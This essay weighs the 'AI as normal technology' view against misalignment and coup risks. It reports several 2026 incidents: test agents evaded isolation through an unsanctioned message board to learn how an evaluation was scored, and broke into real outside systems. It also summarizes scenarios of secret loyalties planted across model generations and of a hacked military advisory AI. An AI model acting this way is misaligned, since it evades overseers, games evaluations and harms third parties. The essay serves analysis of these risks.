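*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison between AI and an asteroid. An asteroid follows a single path that better measurements can determine, while the outcome with AI depends on billions of deployment choices, hostile users and behavior that nobody foresaw. In that respect AI resembles nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use as their example of a risk where observation cannot resolve the uncertainty.

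Researchers can measure whether a given training method tends to produce deceptive models, but they cannot measure today whether every company and government will refuse for decades to give such models too much power, because that depends on what people decide. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends mostly on those decisions. The risk from the machines themselves may therefore be speculative in their sense, but the protection they describe is as unpredictable as any other human conduct.

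### How quickly people are putting AI to use

Their historical evidence for slow adoption is the forty-year delay in electrifying factories, which they take from a study by Paul A. David. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan adds that companies expecting AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for employees are repeating the mistake of factory owners who merely swapped steam engines for electric motors.

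David's history is good evidence about how long a technology takes to raise productivity, but weaker evidence about how soon people install it. Dynamos were widespread for decades before they raised productivity. The danger from a misaligned system begins at installation, when somebody connects it to something important, whether or not that is profitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more direct evidence on high-stakes decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety is a major reason for this slow adoption. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in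 hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this explain why hospitals are cautious, but hospitals were already using this tool before anyone found the error.

For general use, the Knight essay relied on a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labor productivity by less than one percentage point. Newer figures show wider use but a similar gap between trying AI and depending on it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, it is above 60%. These figures count firms, so a company that uses AI occasionally counts as much as one that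 depends on it.

In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% said they used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

The wider economy also looks ordinary. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American data that spring. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed exposed to automation. In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan said that programmers had taken up coding agents unusually fast, but most had not become redundant. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of their work,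 and the rest, such as finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for what gets released, has not shrunk. When companies blamed AI for layoffs, Narayanan and Kapoor found financial pressure behind every case they examined.

Critics object more to the technologies AI is compared with than to the adoption figures. The Knight essay suggests that, measured by hours of use, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are closer parallels, and that these became widespread within years. It adds that surveys of adults leave out AI use through companies' own software. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 survey, but the Census and McKinsey surveys cover companies and also suggest a gradual change.

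These figures are strong evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but only indirect evidence about whether AI systems stay under control. None of them measures how many AI systems can spend money, change records or run code without a person's approval. A company can give an agent that kind of access without laying anyone off or earning anything from AI, and a person can use a chatbot every day without giving it any such access.

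Narayanan's team studied the reliability of AI agents by measuring whether they succeed consistently, cope with small changes in their surroundings, recognize their own failures, and avoid irreversible damage when they fail. Over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now people can have agents with only two of three properties: general-purpose, automated, and deployed where the stakes are high. Companies that notice this have a good reason to withhold authority from agents, but many didn't notice in time. Narayanan describes firms that hurried to automate their processes and learned the limits afterwards, in some cases because an agent had deleted their production data.

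### Fast adoption inside the laboratories

The companies that build AI are among its fastest adopters. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has written about 90% of its own code. The agent doesn't necessarily decide what to build. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that when leading agents were asked to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced. But an agent that writes most of a company's code needs access to that code and to computers to run it on.

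An average for the whole economy hides how unevenly AI is adopted. If a quarter of businesses use AI and most of them use it lightly, the typical business is in little danger from it. But a misalignment catastrophe could begin in one of the few places that have the most capable models, the computing power to run them in large numbers, and the means of training their successors. Those places are also the least likely to adopt AI slowly. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage poorly controlled AI because it will be too error-prone to make business sense. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the leading laboratories are in a race and may tolerate errors to move faster. Some people at these laboratories also believe that the best protection against catastrophe is for a safety-minded company to reach superintelligence first, which gives even those worried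 about catastrophe a reason to hurry.

Armed forces are also early adopters. According to the same critique, the US military already uses AI widely, and the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their analysis, so their argument that institutions hand over power slowly does not cover the military, which has the most power to hand over.

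### Agents that nobody had given power

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis by writing that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They therefore thought the speed of development mattered less than many people feared. In the summer of 2026, several AI systems caused harm while their developers were still testing them, which cast doubt on the thesis.

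The best known of these is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, and OpenAI said the following week that two of its most capable models were responsible. In August the evaluator METR published an investigation of the agents' behavior, carried out with the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the three investigators, has the tagline "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

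More cases followed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through an old wiki despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems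 during tests.

These incidents all occurred in tests of hacking ability, where people had asked the models to attack something, so they are poor evidence about how an office assistant behaves. They are better evidence about the first link in Narayanan and Kapoor's chain. No organization had given these agents more authority after watching them succeed in lesser roles. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a mistake, and OpenAI's agents obtained access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. In both cases, the agents' capabilities gave them power over other people's computers before anyone had adopted them.

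People who accept these facts still disagree about what went wrong. Many in AI safety see an alignment failure that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Security practitioners mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, go further and argue that it is wrong to describe the agents as rogue. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behavior, rather than on how managers designed and ran the tests, risk helping OpenAI defend itself. By November the investigators included a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. California sued OpenAI later that month, according to the Los Angeles Times.

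The managers are probably to blame, but that doesn't save the argument that slow adoption will keep AI systems under control. It depends on people keeping capable systems away from power. If OpenAI's managers failed to do so with a system built to attack computers, during a test of how dangerous it was, then the human part of the safeguard failed where one would expect unusual care.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor answer

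Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. In their September essay, they write that they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also write that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, because they underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

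They keep the rest of their position. They say known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so companies should use them and pay for better ones. They agree with the security practitioners that the incidents were mainly a security failure, but deny that thirty-year-old security methods are enough for agents. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They think the danger comes from specific things it can do, and that hacking stands out because an agent can do it without human help. They propose strengthening defenses against each of these dangers.

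Narayanan and Kapoor add that the incidents support their expectation that AI progress will be continuous. The agents' behavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, and even the modest harm they caused provoked a fierce reaction. If small, visible failures always come first, as they did in 2026, people will have time to respond. But the agents hid their behavior badly because their capabilities were limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits to recede, so better agents may leave fewer traces. An early warning also helps only if companies change their practices in response, which they could have done after earlier, smaller signs of deception in their models.

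None of these answers relies on alignment. In a November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor had already agreed with the "AI 2027" writers that alignment is unsolved and that on the current path AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They ruled out giving current systems autonomous control of data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

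The agreement is useful to both sides, but it is a problem for the idea that systems should be given more power as they prove reliable. If evaluations often miss misalignment, a clean record is weak evidence that giving a system more power is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the other layers remain, including access limits, monitoring and defenses outside the model. That answer is consistent, but it requires those layers to work even when a system has passed every test. It also means that the testing discussed at length in the Knight essay serves mainly to catch incompetence rather than misalignment.

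The two sides still disagree about whether such controls would work against strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI won't emerge in a laboratory, because building it will require long feedback from the real world. If they are right, slow adoption delays the arrival of the most dangerous systems as well as their use. But slow adoption elsewhere would not delay strong AGI if a laboratory can build it without that feedback.

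### How much protection slow adoption gives

Slow adoption substantially lowers the risk that people will put misaligned AI systems in charge of important things too early. But a misaligned system may also take power that nobody gave it, starting from a laboratory or a test, and hesitation by hospitals and banks does little to prevent that.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that transformative AI would carry a 10% risk of a misalignment catastrophe, with 7 percentage points coming from power that people hand to AI systems and 3 from power that the systems take. If slow adoption removes nine-tenths of the first part and none of the second, the total risk falls to 3.7%. If the split is 3 and 7 instead, it falls only to 7.3%. Nobody knows the true split. Before 2026 a reasonable person could have attributed nearly all the risk to power that people hand over, but the test incidents make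 that harder to defend.

Slow adoption might even increase the second part. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of a misaligned agent. A hospital may take years to replace vulnerable software, while an agent that finds the flaw can exploit it the same day. Defenders who are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to find such flaws themselves.

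The most important assumption is therefore that the companies developing the most capable systems will restrict what those systems can reach, from training onward and under competitive pressure, and that the restrictions will hold as the systems improve. This assumption is narrower than slow adoption, and electrification and the Gallup survey are not evidence about it. The existing evidence is mixed. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the necessary methods existed in July 2026, but OpenAI had not applied them adequately.

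Kapoor and Narayanan say they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given the right investment and policy. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want research on better controls, usable tools that put existing research into practice, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. The last proposal is in tension with their own framework, in which organizational change is the slowest stage and takes decades, while models improve within months. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and changing their habits is a smaller job for regulators than reorganizing an economy. Aviation and car regulators have brought about comparable changes by threatening to take away a license.

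## Whether slow adoption also protects against people seizing power

Slow adoption protects against a misaligned system mainly by delaying when people give it power. It protects against people seizing power only if they need AI to be in wide use already. Forethought says that two of its three risk factors for coups, AI workforces loyal to one leader and secret loyalties, depend on governments and militaries having deployed AI, while the third, exclusive access to the best systems, does not. A few people might also gain lasting economic power as AI replaces the labor that everyone else sells, and this route depends most on adoption. All of these scenarios assume AI far more capable than today's.

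### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A head of state who wants to stay in office illegally has to persuade armed people to help. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that this is very hard in the United States, because American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too. Robots that replaced them would have whatever loyalties their makers and buyers chose. Davidson thinks current law might even permit a robot army that just obeyed the commander in chief, because the Constitution's drafters did not have robots in mind.

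A government could buy robots that make a coup possible without anyone planning one at the time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials hurry to buy robots as tensions with a rival power rise. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict, so in some circumstances they will carry out an illegal order. Civilian ministries also matter, because governments have many legal powers that they rarely use for lack of staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader enforce the law selectively against every opponent at once.

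Slow adoption does protect against a robot coup, since the coup would require robots. But an army wouldn't have to automate fully. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson suggests that 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. An army could therefore have few robots overall and still have enough near the capital for a coup.

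It is unclear whether armies would adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay leaves out military AI. Its examples of caution come from places like hospitals, where faulty tools harm patients and rivals pose no threat of attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi put the case for slow military adoption to Rose Hadshar, who wrote the coup report with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. The case was that established suppliers resist replacement, procurement takes a long time, and people distrust technology they don't understand. Hadshar agreed that procurement can be very slow, but pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. Hadshar also worries about slowness itself, because an army that adopts AI slowly doesn't develop a habit of vetting it properly, and adoption could be "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast".

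The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence that armies could automate quickly than it looks. It shows how fast a government can invent a weapon in wartime, but using that weapon took only a few aircrews. Replacing infantry would mean manufacturing and maintaining large numbers of robots and reorganizing the army around them, which is closer to the slow process of electrifying factories. Still, someone plotting a coup would need robots to replace only part of the army, and a government that fears losing a war may treat the risk of a coup as theoretical. Slow adoption is therefore decent protection in peacetime, but it is unreliable in a crisis.

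### Loyalties that nobody can see

Slow adoption offers less protection against secret loyalties. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of an AI company's engineers with AI systems that follow orders. The executive tells them to build the next generation so that it serves the executive while appearing to serve its users. That generation builds the same hidden loyalty into its successors. Eventually the company sells one of them to the armed forces, which test it carefully, find nothing wrong and give it control of weapons.

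Slow adoption by the armed forces delays only their purchase of AI systems. It doesn't delay the earlier steps, which happen inside AI companies, where adoption is fast. A cautious army could wait ten years and then buy a system whose loyalties somebody had set nine years earlier.

The delay is still useful if auditors spend it learning to find hidden loyalties. Forethought thinks they may fail anyway, particularly if the company is so far ahead that outsiders have only weaker AI to check its systems with. For now, the company's own staff are a bigger obstacle to planting such a loyalty. When Forethought wrote its report in 2025, planting one in a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. This becomes less of an obstacle as AI takes over the research, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

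### Workers who lose their leverage

Everyone now has labor they can withhold, so a government that mistreats its citizens risks strikes and lost tax revenue. Hadshar's main economic worry, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that AI will eventually do all valuable work, leaving most people with nothing to withhold. The closest existing parallel is the resource curse, the tendency of states that live off oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only healthy democracy among them. Its institutions may have protected it, or it may just depend less on oil. If the degree of dependence explains the difference, a state that took nearly all its revenue from AI would be worse off than any of them.

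Slow adoption is strong protection here, because people keep their leverage until employers replace them. If that takes fifty years, citizens can still strike during that time, and the government still needs their taxes. They could use those years to change tax law or strengthen their institutions.

They could also fail to use it. Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people vote today although they produce nothing, so democracies evidently value citizens for other reasons. Hadshar accepted this but didn't think it was robust, since only a minority of the world's people live in democracies. Elections might also continue while biased AI systems run by technology companies chose the candidates. Both thought a gradual transition had its own danger, because a generation after the economy stopped needing most people, those in charge might no longer see a reason to listen to them.

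In one version of the economic route, nobody else has to adopt AI. A company or country grows so fast that it comes to account for 99% of world production, which Davidson has called outgrowing the world. A company that ran its own factories with its own AI workers wouldn't have to wait for other firms to reorganize. But it would still have to build the factories, and Hadshar says the scenario depends on recursive self-improvement producing very fast progress. Anyone who expects slow adoption because physical constraints limit its pace will doubt this scenario for the same reason.

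### What a few people can do with a better model

Someone with exclusive access to a powerful model can use it without waiting for any institution to adopt it. Forethought expects access to narrow as rising costs leave fewer companies at the frontier and as fewer people inside each company can use its best models. Many researchers now use the strongest models because their work requires it, but if AI takes over that work, only a handful of executives may still have access. They could also exempt themselves from the restrictions that apply to everyone else, and senior officials could demand the same exemption on national security grounds.

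How much slow adoption hinders people trying to seize power depends on what they use AI for. Strategic advice requires the least beyond the AI itself, since a politician could privately ask an adviser better than any human which court to weaken first and how to justify it. Hacking requires a vulnerable target, and most institutions run on vulnerable computers. Designing weapons requires the most, because somebody then has to build them. Even so, Forethought describes one path to a military coup that works even if the state's own army has deployed no AI. The plotters secretly build their own force, using machines for the design and manufacturing so that no human workers can raise the alarm. This would take very advanced robotics, so it is the path that people who expect slow physical change have most reason to doubt.

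One mild case of exclusive access came in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

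This was a sensible precaution, but it let one company decide who could use the best hacking tool in existence. Forethought had predicted a year earlier that developers would withhold abilities like advanced hacking for safety reasons. A company with bad intentions could give the same reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. However, Glasswing had many participants, so it was very different from one executive working alone.

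Fewer people knew about the encryption findings later that year. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

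So for a time, two companies and one government knew of weaknesses in other people's security that the public didn't know about. They appear to have behaved responsibly. But the number of businesses using AI did not affect who had this knowledge.

Outsiders were also bad at guessing what the laboratories had. In late November, rumors spread for two weeks about a different result, from an internal research version of Claude. Some people claimed it had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that those claims were false. Anthropic's papers described a theoretical quantum attack that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

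In the November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the "AI 2027" writers that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect gains that rapid, but they agreed that secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination, and that governments should watch for it. This warning would make little sense if slow adoption alone made secret gains harmless.

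### How long a lead lasts

The usual reply is that nobody keeps an exclusive capability for long. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between the best AI and what the public can get is "at most a few months, not years". They attribute this to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to leading companies selling access to their systems.

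Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's findings by date, including Barry's comparison of hacking ability, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports separate hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The newest general figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), describe the gap on December 3, 2026.

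| Source | Date | Abilities compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (177 days for the best American one) |

These figures mostly support the reply. The lead that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic also lasted only about five months, which is very little time to take over a country. By late September the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was also good at building exploits. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. That is bad for anyone with software to protect, but it also means that Anthropic's chosen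 partners were no longer the only ones with such abilities.

However, all these measurements count from a model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Forethought says that companies already use models internally for months before release. If insiders get a model four months before the public does, and an open-weight equivalent takes another three months to appear, insiders are seven months ahead of people who depend on open models.

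The same lead in time could also become a much larger lead in capability. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found in early 2026 amounted to 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If automated research made progress ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since closed part of that gap, but rivals may not follow the next jump as quickly.

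Anyone who has an equally good model still needs computers to run it on. Hadshar expects rich people and companies to have far more computing power than everyone else, and so to get far more AI labor. A newspaper with a downloaded model and two rented servers would have much less AI labor than a company running millions of copies of the same model.

Slow adoption widens the gap further, because a capable model protects only the people who use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plotters start using a new system at once and an equivalent becomes public seven months later. If a legislature's staff then need three years to buy it, learn it and trust it, the plotters have a 43-month lead, compared with 13 months if the staff need only six months. In this situation slow adoption is part of the danger, and how quickly rival laboratories catch up matters less than how quickly courts, legislatures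 and journalists adopt the new systems.

Software updates offer a small real example. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

### From criminals to officials and executives

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs doesn't carry over to misuse because, as they remark, attackers need not wait for organizations to adopt AI. They have in mind people who would use AI to hack computers or make biological weapons. The danger of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how resilient society is.

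Their point applies equally to a chief executive, who doesn't need a procurement office's approval to use the company's own model, and to a head of state who has obtained private access. Either could use AI to break into a rival's email or search a constitution for loopholes. The head of state even has an advantage over the criminal, because a head of state can already legally command troops and appoint officials.

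Exclusive access to AI can speed up a bid for power, but keeping power still requires getting institutions to cooperate or replacing the people in them. Unlike a thief who has emptied a bank account, someone who has taken over a government needs people to keep obeying.

The remedy that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, strengthening defenses throughout society, also works less well against people at the top. They support it with the history of tools that search software for flaws automatically. Those tools have outperformed human experts for years without causing disaster, because they were free and defenders could use them too. Defenders even had an edge, since they could examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders could. But that history doesn't cover a tool that only the attacker has, or an attacker who is in charge of the defenses.

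### Force, compliance and legitimacy

A skeptic can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that a better model would let anyone take over a country. A coup needs armed people, a population that goes along with it, and some claim to be the rightful government, and none of these changes as fast as software.

Davidson's own account of how coups work supports the skeptic. He draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that it will. Nobody wants to fight their comrades, so everyone tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy enough important buildings to make the announcement credible. If nobody objects, the remaining soldiers believe it. All of this takes soldiers, and Davidson knows of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its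 own weapons to take over, partly because such companies have nobody to operate them.

People who seize power also need others' cooperation to keep it. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society and people stopped cooperating, which left the country unable to function.

Davidson also concedes that it is "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could stage a coup with only exclusive access to advanced AI, without loyal AI systems in the army and government. The head of state would most obviously use the AI to work out how to get loyal systems into those institutions, but slow adoption would obstruct that plan. The alternative is to build hidden automated factories that quickly produce overwhelming weapons, which Davidson says relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do. He also expects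 AI to master political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because a plan for outmaneuvering a parliament is harder to check than a proof, which developers can check automatically.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that someone whose only asset is a better model could stage a sudden coup, but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual one. In an executive coup, an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists until no check remains. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Forethought also counts more than 200 successful coups by force between 1950 and 2010. The people behind all of these takeovers found enough force and compliance without AI. A leader with much better AI advice than the opposition might win a long political struggle they would otherwise have lost.

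Singh's theory also suggests that if soldiers follow whoever they think has already won, a plotter who controls what they believe needs less force. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few officers hack the system so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. This scenario only requires the army to adopt advisory software, which it could do years before it trusted armed robots.

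Slow adoption does more to keep a seizure of power from becoming permanent than to prevent the seizure itself. Extreme power concentration has to last, and a ruler who still depends on other people can lose their cooperation, as the government in Ghana did. Replacing all of those people would require adopting AI on a very large scale. A ruler could speed up adoption by scrapping procurement rules, ignoring regulators and dismissing staff who object, but would find it harder to speed up manufacturing reliable robots or reorganizing every ministry around AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such changes take decades, the ruler would depend throughout that time on people who could still refuse to cooperate.

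## Power concentration that needs only modest AI

A ruler who still depends on people can use today's AI, such as facial recognition and automated analysis of messages, to find out which of them are likely to refuse to cooperate. Neither tool requires AI that could replace a general. The risk of power concentration that remains if AI stays modest depends on how much power such tools can give a government or a company.

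Narayanan and Kapoor call such dangers "systemic" risks, a category that also includes inequality and the decline of the free press. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if AI is normal technology, these are far more important than catastrophic risks, because systemic risks come from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests. They cite the precedent of the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation to fast-growing cities and provoked socialism and Marxism.

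Systemic risks could be "far more important" than catastrophic ones just because the catastrophic risks had shrunk to almost nothing, even if the systemic ones stayed the same size. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate the absolute size of these risks. They compare their view to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" existential risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually wear down political and economic institutions. They agree with the accumulative view that gradual harm deserves more attention, but they think the result is unlikely to be existential. Citing them as evidence that modest AI could produce a permanent oligarchy therefore goes further than they do.

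### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence that existing AI strengthens a government comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether local police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They matched these with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One of these contracts, from a city police department in Heilongjiang Province, required a system to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the province's entire population.

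When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it rather than following an existing plan.

Cities with more unrest might still differ from others in ways that also affect what their police buy, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain affects whether a local protest happens, but it gives police no reason to buy surveillance systems. When the researchers counted only the unrest predicted by the combination of local weather and protests elsewhere, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone, without protests elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

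It is harder to tell whether the systems reduce unrest. Police buy them where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places could make the technology seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually leads to unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police had already accumulated more AI. Facial-recognition systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, made no such difference, so the effect probably comes from the policing rather than the general wealth or modernity of the places that buy AI.

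Police forces that bought more of this AI later hired fewer staff, and those they hired were more often skilled desk workers. A government with such a police force depends on the loyalty of fewer officers, though it still needs people to make arrests. Spending on repression also helped pay for better tools, some of which could be used for more repression. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and it was three times as likely to start exporting.

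Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, though they add the word "yet". The Communist Party had already governed for 65 years when their unrest data begin. They found that AI makes local protest less likely under a government that was already secure, but this is little evidence about whether AI could turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Still, the technology they studied is very modest and predates the current chatbots, so a skeptic who expects no further progress would still have to accept these results.

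### Small growth and a shift in power

A government can use AI to control people even when no single company dominates the market. Beraja and colleagues counted 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, of which 1,095 had at least one public security contract. The police had many suppliers to choose from, but competition among them did not protect the people on camera.

Companies themselves can gain power from AI, but how much depends on what they sell. Nvidia dominates the design of the chips that train and run leading models, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. In mid-2025, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received about 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure. Competition is closer among the models, since open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. Hardware owners are more likely to have lasting market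 power, because a new chip factory takes years to build while a customer can switch models in days.

Even there, a large market share is much less than power over a society. The US government, for example, decides which countries Nvidia may sell its best chips to.

Low expectations of AI's economic effects don't justify dismissing power concentration either. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects little growth from AI and still worries about who benefits. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. About 20% of the work in the economy consists of tasks that AI could affect, and companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within a decade, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 14%, the whole economy saves roughly two-thirds of one percent. Acemoglu thought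 the true figure was probably lower, about 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

The estimate is based on what AI could do in 2023, and its list of profitable tasks looks short now that coding agents exist. But Acemoglu also predicted that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work even with so little growth, and that prediction doesn't depend on the exact total.

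An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. AI raises output to 100.66 and lowers the workers' share from 60% to 58%. The workers now get about 58.4 and the owners about 42.3. The economy has hardly grown, but the owners' income has risen by nearly 6% and the workers' income has fallen. The owners may or may not be able to turn that gain into political power, and a legislature could reverse a change of this size with a tax.

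### The US government and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and one of its AI suppliers fought over who decides what existing AI may do. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) contains most of the undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, raised no security concern about those limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company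 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

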